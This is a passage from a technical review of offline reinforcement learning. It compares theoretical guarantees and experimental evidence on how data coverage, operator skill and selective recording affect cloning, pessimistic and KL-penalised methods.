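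The permanent term represents the gap between the behaviour policy and the optimal one, which cloning reproduces even with unlimited data. For a complete log, the term overstates this gap. If the log records the behaviour policy from the same starting states, discounts later steps in the same way and contains no negative rewards, every state-action pair appears at least 1/C times as often as under the optimal policy. The behaviour policy therefore earns at least 1/C of the optimal return. At C = 1.01, it loses at most 0.01, rather than the 0.05 the term implies.

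The factor H matters when the log is incomplete. Suppose operators earn reward steadily until their first mistake and nothing afterwards, and have a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If someone deletes everything after each mistake, C is about 1.01, although the operators lose 0.09 of the return at a horizon of 10. This loss can exceed 0.05 because the bound holds only up to a constant. Restoring the deleted steps raises C to about 1.10. A low C can therefore make the operators seem closer to expert performance than they were.

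### What expert data cannot teach

With perfect expert data, C is 1 and only SH/N remains in the cloning bound. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because every learner has some task where an expert's log still leaves it with a loss of about SH/N. In states missing from the log, a pessimistic learner has no more information than a cloned policy, so both must guess.

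Imitation can even do better when the data are good but not perfect. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a single decision and find that choosing the most frequently logged action achieves a better rate than pessimism. When C is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the entries, so counting identifies it without comparing noisy rewards. The clone in the bound above has a permanent loss because it instead copies the operators' frequencies, including their occasional mistakes.

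Later work also changed the picture of how cloning copes with long tasks. The older bound grows with the square of the episode's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which scores a policy by the probability it gives to the recorded actions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the loss after n episodes is at most about

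$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear.

This is consistent with the SH/N of Kumar and colleagues, who count steps instead of episodes. An episode has about H steps, so N is about nH and SH/N becomes S/n. If the reward can reach 1 at every step, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. The bound measures the loss relative to the expert, whom Foster and colleagues do not assume to be optimal, so a policy cloned from a poor expert can have a small loss and still perform poorly.

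### The claimed advantage of noisy data

Kumar and colleagues also argue that pessimistic learning from noisy data can beat cloning from the same amount of expert data. They assume that every pair which the optimal policy visits with a frequency of b/H or more makes up at least a share b of the log. The bound then becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{CS}{N}$$

The paper sets b to √H/N, which makes the largest term √H, and compares this with a loss of order H for cloning. Neither figure is informative when returns are capped at 1, because no policy can lose more than 1, and at a horizon of 100 the figures are 10 and 100. With this b, a pair needs only about √H entries in the log, which is too few to bring the bound below 1.

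A larger b makes the bound informative, but then cloning from expert data looks better. With 100 states, a horizon of 10, a million steps, C near 1 and b = 0.001, the bound is about 0.14. The stated result omits a term from the proof, Sb, which covers states that the optimal policy visits too rarely for the assumption to apply. Adding it raises the bound to 0.24. The bound for cloning a million steps of expert data is SH/N = 0.001.

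So the theorem does not prove that noisy data are better. The reasoning behind it is still plausible, because a critic can learn which actions to avoid from failed attempts near the expert's path, and noisy data gave better results in the same paper's experiments.

### Critical states

Even with near-expert data, rewards may help if most decisions leave room for error. For example, many movements will do while the arm is far from the mug, but only a few will when the gripper closes. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if it has a large set of actions whose value is within ε/H of the best, for a small ε, and the remaining actions are clearly worse. They assume that any policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per episode.

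Under further conditions, a policy-constraint method, which restricts the learned policy to well-recorded actions, provably does at least as well as cloning, up to a constant. In non-critical states, its chance of picking a bad action falls exponentially with the number of recordings, N. The corresponding error for cloning falls only as 1/N, because cloning cannot distinguish harmless variations from harmful ones.

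The proof's two conditions are hard to satisfy together. The first is that C is at most 1 + 1/N, so a log of N steps must contain, on average, fewer than one action that the optimal policy would never take. The second is that every action is recorded some minimum number of times in every state. Both can hold if the optimal policy itself uses every action, but they can hardly both hold if some actions are mistakes. The result is therefore more useful as a precise statement of the intuition than as a guarantee for real logs.

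### One improvement step or several

Some methods estimate the value of the behaviour policy, then shift the policy once towards actions with high advantage. Full offline reinforcement learning repeats this, each time evaluating the policy it has just produced. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the benefit of repetition. The bound rises with the total improvement still available from the log at each step, and falls with an estimation error of about √(CH/N).

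The ten-move task from the previous section shows why repeating the improvement helps. The reward is 1 only if all ten moves are correct, and the operators get each move right half the time. Suppose each improvement multiplies an action's probability by exp(2A), where A is its exact advantage under the current policy, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At the last move, choosing correctly raises the expected reward by 1. At the first move, it raises it by only 0.002, because the operators will probably make a mistake later. One improvement therefore makes the correct choice much more likely at the last move but barely more likely at the first.

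| Improvement steps | Completes the task |
|---|---|
| 0 (the operators) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 55% |

Getting the early moves right matters more once the later ones improve. The KL penalty in the previous section kept pulling the policy back toward the operators' behavior, and that policy completed this task 2% of the time. Here each step starts from the previous policy, so the operators' influence fades.

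The theorem covers a version in which the policy stores a separate preference for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues put the gain from about H steps at order H, but the cap on returns again rules this out. The theorem still supports the weaker conclusion that further steps help as long as the log contains actions with a clear advantage and enough data to identify them.

### Guarantees relative to a weaker policy

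For policy-constraint methods, Kumar and colleagues give a guarantee that does not refer to the optimal policy. The algorithm excludes every state-action pair whose share of the log is below a threshold. A policy counts as covered if its total discounted time on excluded pairs is at most a small number U. The learned policy then falls short of the best covered policy by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N} + 2U$$

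If the operators rarely used the middle of the shelf, the best-covered policy may put every mug near the edge, and a robot that does the same satisfies the guarantee. Raising the threshold excludes more good actions, while lowering it admits actions with too little data. U must be well below 0.5 for the bound to be informative.

This constraint only requires that an action appear often enough in the logged data. If both exceed the threshold, an action logged 5% of the time is as acceptable as one logged 90% of the time. TD3+BC and fixed KL penalties do not use such a threshold, so the theorem does not show that they come close to the best covered policy.

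Safe policy improvement sets a still lower standard: the learned policy should, with high probability, perform at least about as well as the behaviour policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. For pairs below a threshold, SPIBB copies the behaviour policy's probability exactly. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

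Suppose operators place a mug at the left edge 55% of the time, at the right edge 40% and in the middle 5%, and only the middle falls below the threshold. SPIBB keeps the middle at 5% and moves the other 95% to whichever edge has the higher estimated value. It would also keep an error that the operators make 5% of the time at exactly 5%. A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This change loses the guarantee, although the variant was even safer in Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

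The theorem allows the learned policy to fall below the behaviour policy by at most an error margin minus the improvement estimated from the data. If the estimated improvement exceeds the margin, the theorem guarantees a real gain. But the margin is very large in practice. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which presents a softened version of SPIBB, reports results for the original with a threshold of 10 entries. For a task with 100 states, four actions, a horizon of 10 and returns of at most 1, that threshold gives a margin of about 159 at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 25 million entries per pair. On most logs, a threshold that high would make SPIBB copy the behaviour policy everywhere, which meets the guarantee trivially.

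SPIBB also requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. This requirement is realistic when a company wants to improve its own software, but less so when the data come from people.

### Faster rates towards a different target

Recent work on KL penalties appears to promise much more. To come within ε of the best return, standard offline methods need an amount of data that grows as 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, from October 2026, proves that the growth can be 1/ε with a KL penalty. Its first algorithm has the exponential factor described in the previous section. A second one removes that factor by adding pessimism, and needs about

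$$\frac{\eta H^7 S A C_\eta}{\epsilon}$$

logged steps, where A is the number of actions and η is the inverse of the penalty strength. C_η compares the log with the policy that is optimal once the penalty counts.

Here ε measures the distance from this penalised optimum, not from the true one. The paper defines suboptimality using the return minus the KL penalty and states that the guarantee concerns that objective. In the earlier example with a penalty strength of 0.5, operators chose the middle of the shelf 10% of the time, and the penalised optimum was to choose it 45% of the time. A robot could therefore have zero suboptimality by this measure and still put 55% of its mugs at the edge.

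Changing the target also makes the data requirement easier to meet. When the reference policy is the behaviour policy, the penalised optimum uses only actions that the operators sometimes took, so C_η is always finite. If they never used the middle of the shelf, C for the true optimum is infinite, but the KL guarantee still holds because its target never uses the middle either. The data must still cover the target, and *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for the single-decision version of the problem.

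Weakening the penalty brings the target closer to the true optimum but loses the fast rate. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows this for a learner that can query a simulator about any state and action, so coverage is not an issue. If the reference policy chooses all A actions equally often, the penalised optimum is within βH ln A of the true one, where β is the penalty strength. An accuracy of ε therefore requires a β of about ε/(H ln A), and at that strength the required data again grows as 1/ε². *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows the same return to the slow rate for single decisions with a penalty that swaps the two policies in the KL formula.

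At the other extreme, a very strong penalty makes the problem trivial. Liu proves that the reference policy has a penalised suboptimality of at most H³/(8β). With a horizon H of 10 and a penalty strength β of 1,250, copying the reference policy comes within 0.1 of the penalised optimum without any data.

*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) proves a fast rate towards the true optimum under a different condition. It assumes that the log covers an optimal policy and that the best action in each state beats every worse one by at least some fixed gap. The loss then falls as 1/K for K episodes, because once the value errors are smaller than the gap, the learner picks the right action and doesn't need more precision. The bound is inversely proportional to the gap, so it offers little when good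 and bad actions have nearly equal values.

### What depends on coverage and what on average skill

Two logs of a million steps show how much the guarantees differ. Both come from a task with 100 states, a horizon of 10 and an optimal return of 1. In log A, skilled operators average a return of 0.9 but never make a particular movement that the optimal policy needs. In log B, 5% of the episodes are optimal and the rest return 0, so the average is 0.05. The figure for pessimistic learning again omits constants and logarithms.

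| Method | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with unlimited data | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Pessimistic learning | No guarantee relative to the optimum | At least 0.84 |
| Safe policy improvement | Not far below 0.9 | Not far below 0.05 |
| KL-penalised learning | Near a target that never makes the missing movement | Near a target that depends on the penalty strength |

The operators' average skill determines the result of cloning and sets the standard for safe policy improvement. For pessimistic learning, the failures that make up 95% of log B matter only because they dilute the useful entries. More data of the same mixture makes up for that, but more data like log A would never supply the missing movement. KL-penalised learning depends on both average skill and coverage, since the operators' habits shape the target and the log must contain enough data to reach it.

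Most of these results assume a table with a separate entry for each state. According to Che, when a learner must generalise across states, as a neural network does, single-policy coverage is still enough under strong assumptions about the task, such as rewards and transitions being linear in known features. But if the learner can only represent one policy's value function correctly, some tasks need an impractically large amount of data even with that coverage.

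No one can calculate C from a log alone, because it depends on which states the unknown optimal policy would visit. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are difficult to check and suggest relying on knowledge of the task. For a mug-placing robot, that means asking whether the operators ever made the movements a good policy would need, and whether most of their mistakes were easy to recover from.

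## What experiments show about data quality

The bounds treat the operators' average skill and the log's coverage as separate properties. In real logs, more skill often means less coverage, because skilled operators repeat the same few good movements. To separate their effects, researchers build datasets that differ in known ways and train the same algorithms on each.

### Measuring skill and coverage

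Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defined one number for each property. Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return of the episodes in a dataset, rescaled so that data from a random policy score 0 and data from the best policy found in online training score 1. State-action coverage (SACo) is a ratio of counts:

$$\text{SACo} = \frac{\text{distinct state-action pairs in the dataset}}{\text{distinct state-action pairs in a reference dataset}}$$

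The reference dataset has the same number of entries as the log being measured and contains everything an online learner did during training. A log that repeats one perfect episode 1,000 times has a trajectory quality (TQ) of about 1 and a state-action coverage (SACo) near 0.

The study used six small deterministic tasks: two classic control problems, two grid mazes and two simplified Atari-style games. For each task, the researchers recorded five kinds of data: data from a random policy, data from an expert, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, data from an expert that acted at random 20% of the time, and the full history of an online learner. They made five versions of each, for a total of 150 datasets. They then trained nine algorithms five times on every dataset, which produced 6,750 policies.

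Behaviour cloning did well only when trajectory quality (TQ) was high, as expected of a method that copies its data. The deep Q-network (DQN) and two of its variants needed high state-action coverage (SACo) to do well, which fits the earlier account of extrapolation error, since they have no term to keep them near the data. Three methods that stay near the behaviour policy, including CQL, did well when either measure was high or both were moderate. When TQ was high, cloning performed about as well as the best of these methods.

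SACo counts every distinct state-action pair, whether or not it is useful, unlike the coverage in the theoretical bounds. An operator who drops a mug in 1,000 new ways raises SACo without recording anything useful for learning a good policy.

The study also compares typical combinations of TQ and SACo and does not vary one while holding the other fixed. Among its five recipes, expert data had high TQ and mostly low SACo, and random data had the reverse. Schweighofer and colleagues scored each run by the best policy it reached at any check in the simulator, but someone with only a log could not tell which policy that was.

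*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applied offline learning to factory scheduling, where the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. Performance correlated more strongly with state-action coverage (SACo) than with the quality of the recorded schedules, and random schedules made effective training data. According to the paper, this is because the rewards along the way add up exactly to the final objective and every method of building a schedule takes the same number of steps. Even a bad schedule therefore gives complete feedback on each choice. A mug-placing arm would learn much less from random button presses, since it would rarely lift a mug. Even in scheduling, the paper notes, the data must be dense enough around the states that a good policy visits.

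### Expert data against noisy data

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a learner can gain more from noisy data than from the same amount of expert data. Their theorem gives little support for such an advantage, but their experiments give considerably more. In the simplest of three robot tasks, called open-grasp, a simulated arm must open a drawer and grasp an object. The other two tasks add steps before opening the drawer. The arm works from camera images and earns a reward only if it succeeds. The expert data came from a script, and the noisy data, which included failed attempts, came from a noisy version of that script.

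These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Default CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

On open-grasp, replacing cloning with tuned CQL added about 19 percentage points, and replacing the expert data with noisy data added another 40. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the change in data. This fits the earlier suggestion that a critic can learn from failures near the expert's path. The comparison leaves out cloning on noisy data, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on the critic. Cloning would copy the failures too, but it might also learn from a wider range of states.

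The researchers report that CQL's lead grows with task length. The lead is 59 points on the 40-step open-grasp task and 71 on the 80-step pick-place-open-grasp task. The tasks differ in more than length, so this is weak evidence on its own. CQL with noisy data also beat cloning with expert data across seven Atari games, whose episodes can last 27,000 steps. CQL did much better on these games than a method that improves on the behaviour policy only once, even though the researchers tuned that method with trials in the games.

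An experiment in small grid mazes isolates the effect of unfamiliar starting points. Cloning did best when trained on recordings of an optimal policy. When recordings of the same policy started from different squares than the test did, pessimistic and policy-constraint methods did much better than cloning, although every recorded decision was still correct.

Expert data did not always favour reinforcement learning. In the large AntMaze, cloning reached the goal in 4.8% of attempts and CQL in none, with or without tuning. When the recorded episodes started from more varied positions, tuned CQL rose to 5.1% and cloning fell to 1.3%, but CQL's result varied by 6.9 points over three runs and is hard to distinguish from zero. The same change helped more clearly in the medium maze, where tuned CQL rose from 55.9% to 67.0% and cloning only from 53.2% to 55.2%. With human demonstrations for a simulated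 hand, cloning scored 86.3% at opening a door and CQL scored 79.1%. Neither method succeeded at moving an object to a target.

Kumar and colleagues compared cloning and CQL on 11 combinations of task and expert data. CQL beat cloning on one with its default settings and on eight after tuning, though some margins were small, such as 74.1% against 73.0% on a task with a pen. The researchers tuned CQL without new trials, by watching the critic's estimates during training. If the estimates became extremely negative, they randomly switched off 40% of the units in the critic's layers at each step, a standard way to reduce overfitting. If the estimates stayed stable, they added a different term that lets the network use more of its capacity. They also reported cloning's best result from any point in training, which favoured cloning. A comparison of two algorithms on one dataset may therefore reflect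 the effort spent on each more than it reflects the data.

### Vehicle fleets in three cities

A better behaviour policy can lead to a worse learned policy. In *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schmidt, Gammelli and colleagues (2023) studied how a taxi company can decide where to send its idle self-driving cars. They simulated the fleets using records of taxi trips in New York, Shenzhen and San Francisco, with the company's profit as the reward.

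The researchers first trained a policy online and saved it at about 75% and 90% of its final performance. They recorded 10,000 decisions from each saved version, and as many from a fixed rule that sends cars wherever it expects demand. They then trained CQL on each dataset. Profits are in thousands of dollars, and the last column measures how widely the recorded actions vary:

| City | Behaviour policy | Its profit | Profit after CQL | Spread of actions |
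|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 75% version | 42.6 | 53.1 | 0.42 |
| | 90% version | 50.2 | 52.0 | 0.16 |
| | Fixed rule | 49.6 | 50.9 | 0.03 |
| Shenzhen | 75% version | 45.8 | 61.6 | 0.50 |
| | 90% version | 56.1 | 59.7 | 0.25 |
| | Fixed rule | 55.9 | 57.8 | 0.03 |
| San Francisco | 75% version | 11.6 | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| | 90% version | 13.6 | 14.3 | 0.47 |
| | Fixed rule | 13.1 | 13.6 | 0.04 |

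In Shenzhen, the weaker behaviour policy earned about 10 less than the stronger one, but the policy learned from its data earned about 2 more. The pattern was the same in New York, although the gap of 1.1 is no larger than the reported variation. There was no real difference in San Francisco, where the 90% version's actions were about as varied as those of the 75% version in New York. This may be why its data were no worse to learn from.

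Schmidt and colleagues attribute the results to CQL's penalty, which keeps the learned policy within the range of recorded actions. The policy being trained online explores less as training continues, so CQL can improve less on the 90% version.

Comparing the fixed rule with the 90% version comes closer to isolating the effect of coverage. The rule earned nearly as much in every city, but the 90% version's actions were five to twelve times as varied. In all three cities, CQL earned 0.7 to 1.9 less when trained on the rule's data than on the 90% version's. The rule also chooses different actions, so coverage may not explain the whole gap.

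Narrow data did not hurt performance when the recorded decisions were already good. Trained on data from the fully trained policy, CQL earned 56.4 in New York, 61.9 in Shenzhen and 14.8 in San Francisco, about as much as the policy that generated the data. But when the researchers moved policies trained on New York data to four other cities, the policy trained on the 75% data earned slightly more in each city than the one trained on expert data (60.0 versus 59.3 in Shenzhen, for example). These differences are again no larger than the reported variation.

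### Measuring the inherited error

Most benchmarks have no known optimal policy, so researchers can't calculate how much of the behaviour policy's error a learned policy keeps. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) solves this by choosing the optimal policy first and building the task around it. A randomly generated neural network defines the right action in each state, and the reward depends on how close the learner's action is to the right one. An accuracy of 1 means that every action is exactly right, while a policy that always chooses the middle of the action range averages about 0.75.

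To create flawed data, the researchers blended each optimal action with one from a second, unrelated network. At each step, they drew the weight on the wrong action at random between 0 and a maximum. The second network always gives the same answer in the same state, so this creates a consistent error of varying size, which more recordings would not average out. They trained cloning and IQL on 50,000 steps per dataset. Complexity is the number of layers in the network that defines the right action:

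| Maximum weight on the wrong action | Complexity | Behaviour policy | Cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.840 | 0.770 | 0.780 |

At low complexity, cloning inherited nearly all of the error. Cloning with squared error learns the average of the recorded actions for a state. Those actions all lie on the line between the right action and the wrong one, so their average is as far from the right action as the actions themselves are on average.

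IQL inherited a little over half of the behaviour policy's error. With the maximum weight at 1 and a complexity of 1, the behaviour policy's error was 0.164 and IQL's was 0.088. At a complexity of 10, the errors were 0.183 and 0.100. Halving the maximum weight reduced the behaviour policy's error at the lowest complexity, but IQL inherited 63% of it. The exact shares depend on IQL's settings, which the researchers did not vary.

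In these tasks, the right action earns the full reward in every state, and no state offers better prospects than another. A method therefore only needs to prefer the better recorded actions in each state. Pleiss and colleagues interpret IQL's gain as proof that it can stitch together parts of good episodes, but these tasks don't require stitching. The experiment measures how much error a method copies in single decisions, not how that error grows over a long task.

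At a complexity of 50, cloning scored only 0.803 even with no errors in the log, compared with 0.75 for always choosing the middle. The researchers suggest that 50,000 steps were too few to learn such a complex policy, which would mean that the poor result reflects the amount of data rather than the skill of whoever produced it.

### Where learned policies lose performance

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, investigated which of three problems limits results. The critic may estimate values badly, policy extraction (the step that turns those estimates into a policy) may use them badly, or the policy may fail to generalise to states that are missing from the log.

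Their method was to train the critic first and the policy afterwards, with a different amount of data for each. If more data for the critic raises the return, value learning is holding the result back. If more data for the policy raises it, the problem lies in extraction. Across eight environments and 15,488 runs, they combined three ways of training a critic with three ways of extracting a policy:

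- Weighted cloning is the method IQL uses.
- DDPG+BC trains the policy in much the same way as TD3+BC.
- Sampling draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

In most environments, the choice of policy extraction method mattered more than the choice of critic. DDPG+BC did at least about as well as weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. The difference was greatest on a simulated walker with highly varied, unskilled data, where weighted cloning scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191 with IQL's critic. Switching to a simpler critic that only evaluates the behaviour policy made hardly any difference, with scores of 94 and 193.

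The exception was the large AntMaze, where all three extraction methods scored 0 with the simpler critic but between 12 and 24 with IQL's critic. Rewards in this maze are rare and episodes are long, so the simpler critic's estimates contained almost no information about the goal, and no extraction method can use such estimates.

Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted cloning is weak. First, its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, whereas DDPG+BC can move slightly beyond that range if the critic's estimates rise in that direction. Second, its weights are exponential, so a few entries can dominate and the policy may overfit to them. An entry with weight e¹⁰, for example, counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². Third, its weights are never negative. When each state appears only once in the log, the policy has a single action to copy there, and a low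 weight does not show which action would be better.

This seems to conflict with the bandit test described earlier, in which weighted likelihood came closest to the best action, but that test supplied 10,000 recorded actions for the same decision, so weighting could pick out the good ones. In most robot data, exact states hardly ever repeat. Park and colleagues also compared the methods at their best settings for each amount of data, which someone without a simulator might not find, and they tested only continuous actions.

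To test generalisation, the researchers measured how much IQL's actions differed from those of a near-optimal policy in three sets of states: those used in training, held-out states from the same log, and states the policy reached when it ran. They then trained the policy further online in six D4RL tasks. In many of the tasks, this error fell only in the states the policy itself reached. The error in those states was also the best predictor of the return. They conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can for the logged states, and lose performance mainly in other states.

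An error that stays flat is not necessarily small. IQL continues to clone recorded actions during online training, so an error inherited from the log could also stay flat. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can also mislead when several actions are equally good. They provide stronger evidence in a test on a large maze, where they rewrote the robot's coordinates in another form that contained the same information. Errors on training and held-out states barely changed, but the policy performed much better with the new form because it made smaller errors in the states it reached.

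The same study varied coverage by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions. In the two tasks tested, a maze and a simulated hand manipulating a pen, performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the noise made the actions worse. Park and colleagues therefore advise collecting varied data, particularly around the states that a good policy would visit. The noise was random, so the advice may not apply when operators all make the same mistake.

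In another experiment, researchers shifted each action slightly while the policy ran, in the direction that raised the critic's estimate. This improved results on many of the eight tasks without further training, which supports the view that ordinary policy extraction leaves some of the critic's information unused.

### Later tests of the bottleneck finding

Later experiments partly confirm these findings. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) studied robots that alternate between training on a fixed batch of data and collecting a new batch. Policies trained to maximise the critic's estimate while staying near the data did better after the first batch on nearly every task, but did not improve on any task with further rounds. Methods that train the policy without the critic overtook them because these methods adjusted better as the data changed. The results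 therefore support preferring DDPG+BC for a single log, but perhaps not for a company that plans to keep collecting data.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides policy extraction into smaller parts. A model trained on the log proposes actions, a critic scores them, and a selector picks one. The main limitation is that the selector can only choose from the proposed actions, so performance suffers when good actions are missing or extremely rare. Suppose the operators placed mugs in the middle of the shelf 1% of the time and the model copies them exactly. With 10 proposals, at least one would be the middle about 10% of the time, and with 100 proposals, about 63%. More proposals also make it more likely that the selector will see a rare action that the critic overestimates. An action with a probability of 0.1% appears among 100 proposals almost 10% of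 the time.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three algorithms in a simulated warehouse with several robots. It split recordings of online training into an early, unskilled part and the final, more skilled third. For all three algorithms, the skilled recordings improved performance on the tasks in the data but made only a marginal difference on new ones. Larger datasets did not help much with new tasks either. Still, the unskilled recordings gave the worst results on both kinds of task.

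### Predicting results before training

In *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021) proposed two simple indicators for judging which logs are worth using before training. The first is the gap between the best and the average return in the log, divided by the average. If the best episode returned 100 and the average was 50, the indicator is 1. The second is how random the recorded actions are. They estimated this by cloning the behaviour policy with a model that predicts both an action and its uncertainty, then averaging the uncertainty over the log. They also ranked the logs by each indicator and combined the two rankings, giving the return gap twice the weight.

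They compared these rankings with the improvement that published algorithms had achieved over each dataset's average return. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Datasets | Return gap | Action randomness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from D4RL | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 16 from an industrial control simulator | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

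The combined indicator identified 12 of the 14 datasets in the better halves of the two groups. It was less reliable for picking the best dataset in each group. Its first choice was actually the fourth best among the D4RL datasets and the fifth best among the industrial ones.

Action randomness predicted improvement poorly on the industrial data because some of the behaviour policies were worse than random. Adding randomness raised their average return, which left less to gain. Without those policies' datasets, the correlation between action randomness and improvement rises from 0.13 to 0.83. Random actions can also fail to reach useful states. Learning from random data multiplied HalfCheetah's return many times but barely improved Hopper's.

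The return-gap indicator tracks improvement partly because Swazinna and colleagues divide both by the average return in the log. Suppose that in each of two logs the best episode returned 20 more than the average, and the learned policy earns 10 more than the average. If the average is 10, the indicator is 2 and the improvement is 1. If the average is 100, they are 0.2 and 0.1. Both are ten times larger in the first log, even though the policy gained the same amount in each.

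*Expert or not?* instead tries to predict how well the learned policy will perform. It introduces the Bellman–Wasserstein distance, which compares recorded actions with random ones in the same states. The calculation uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest matching between two distributions. The cost of matching a recorded action a with a random action a′ is

$$Q_b(s,a') - \lVert a'-a\rVert^2$$

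where Q_b is a critic trained to evaluate the behaviour policy. The calculation took about ten minutes on an older graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

The researchers compared the distance measure with the average score of seven algorithms, including behavior cloning, TD3+BC, CQL and IQL. On datasets they made at seven skill levels for each robot, it correlated with that average more strongly than simpler measures did. On the standard D4RL data, higher distances generally went with higher scores, except on Hopper. Hopper's medium-replay data had a lower distance than its medium data (238 versus 306) but a higher average score (76 versus 62).

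Ranking datasets by average reward per step leads to the same mistake, because it puts the five standard datasets in the same order as the new measure for each of the three robots. Hopper has three motors with commands between −1 and 1, so the squared distance between two actions in the formula rarely exceeds about 12. The measure is above 200 for all of Hopper's datasets except the random one, so most of it probably comes from the critic's estimates, which may explain why the two rankings match. The new measure may still better reflect how much the datasets differ in quality. HalfCheetah's medium-expert and expert data led to almost the same score, and their values on the new measure differ by only 5%, while their average rewards differ by 38%.

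The two approaches can favor opposite datasets because they predict different things. Among the 12 D4RL datasets, HalfCheetah's random data allowed the largest relative improvement and its medium-expert data the smallest. The Bellman–Wasserstein distance ranks the medium-expert data far above the random data, and the seven algorithms averaged 80 on the former and 15 on the latter. A company that wants the best final policy would choose the medium-expert data, but one that wants the largest gain over its current practice might choose the random data.

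A quality estimate could also help set the strength of imitation. *Expert or not?* tested 12 settings for the weight TD3+BC gives to value relative to imitation. Higher weights improved results on low-quality data, but worsened them or made no difference on high-quality data. None of these measures detects false rewards or hidden causes, since they are all calculated from the log as recorded.

### What a single average hides

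Schweighofer and colleagues warn that averaging over datasets may not compare algorithms fairly, because each algorithm suits different data. In Fujimoto and Gu's HalfCheetah scores, given earlier, the choice of datasets changes which algorithm ranks higher. Cloning averages 49 and CQL 42 over all five datasets, but without the two that contain expert recordings, cloning averages 24 and CQL 34.

Averaging can also hide a large effect. Pleiss and colleagues tested 15 combinations of error and complexity, and IQL's accuracy exceeded cloning's by an average of only 0.014. In nine of the 15, the data contained little or no error and the two methods were within 0.005 of each other. When the errors were largest and the policy was simple enough to learn, IQL led by 0.07 to 0.08 and removed almost half of the behaviour policy's error.

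## Selective recording, hidden causes and unequal treatment

In most of the experiments so far, the log recorded everything that mattered, and any flaws were in the decisions. A log can also be misleading when the decision-makers are skilled. It may cover only part of what happened, omit the reason for a decision, or show similar people receiving different treatment.

### Recordings that stop early

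Selective recording can sometimes help so much that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On the Hopper robot task, a pessimistic actor-critic method called ATAC often did much better with these false rewards than the behaviour policy or a cloned policy, and in a few cases it beat the same method trained on the true rewards. The robot also stayed upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged that.

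The researchers explain the result with a small grid world, in which an agent earns 1 for touching a key and loses 1 for touching lava. Each recording ended when the agent touched lava or, if it never did, at a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The researchers trained a table-based pessimistic method of the kind analysed earlier, starting from the lowest possible values. It learned to reach the key with each of the three false rewards, whereas cloning failed.

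Suppose such a method plans 20 steps ahead and counts each step without data as −1. Three recordings would then have these totals:

| Recording | Steps without data | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava and stops after 4 steps | 16 | −17 | −16 | −15 |
| Wanders until the limit of 10 steps | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Reaches the key and stays there | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

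The order is the same in every column because the missing steps outweigh the rewards.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem:

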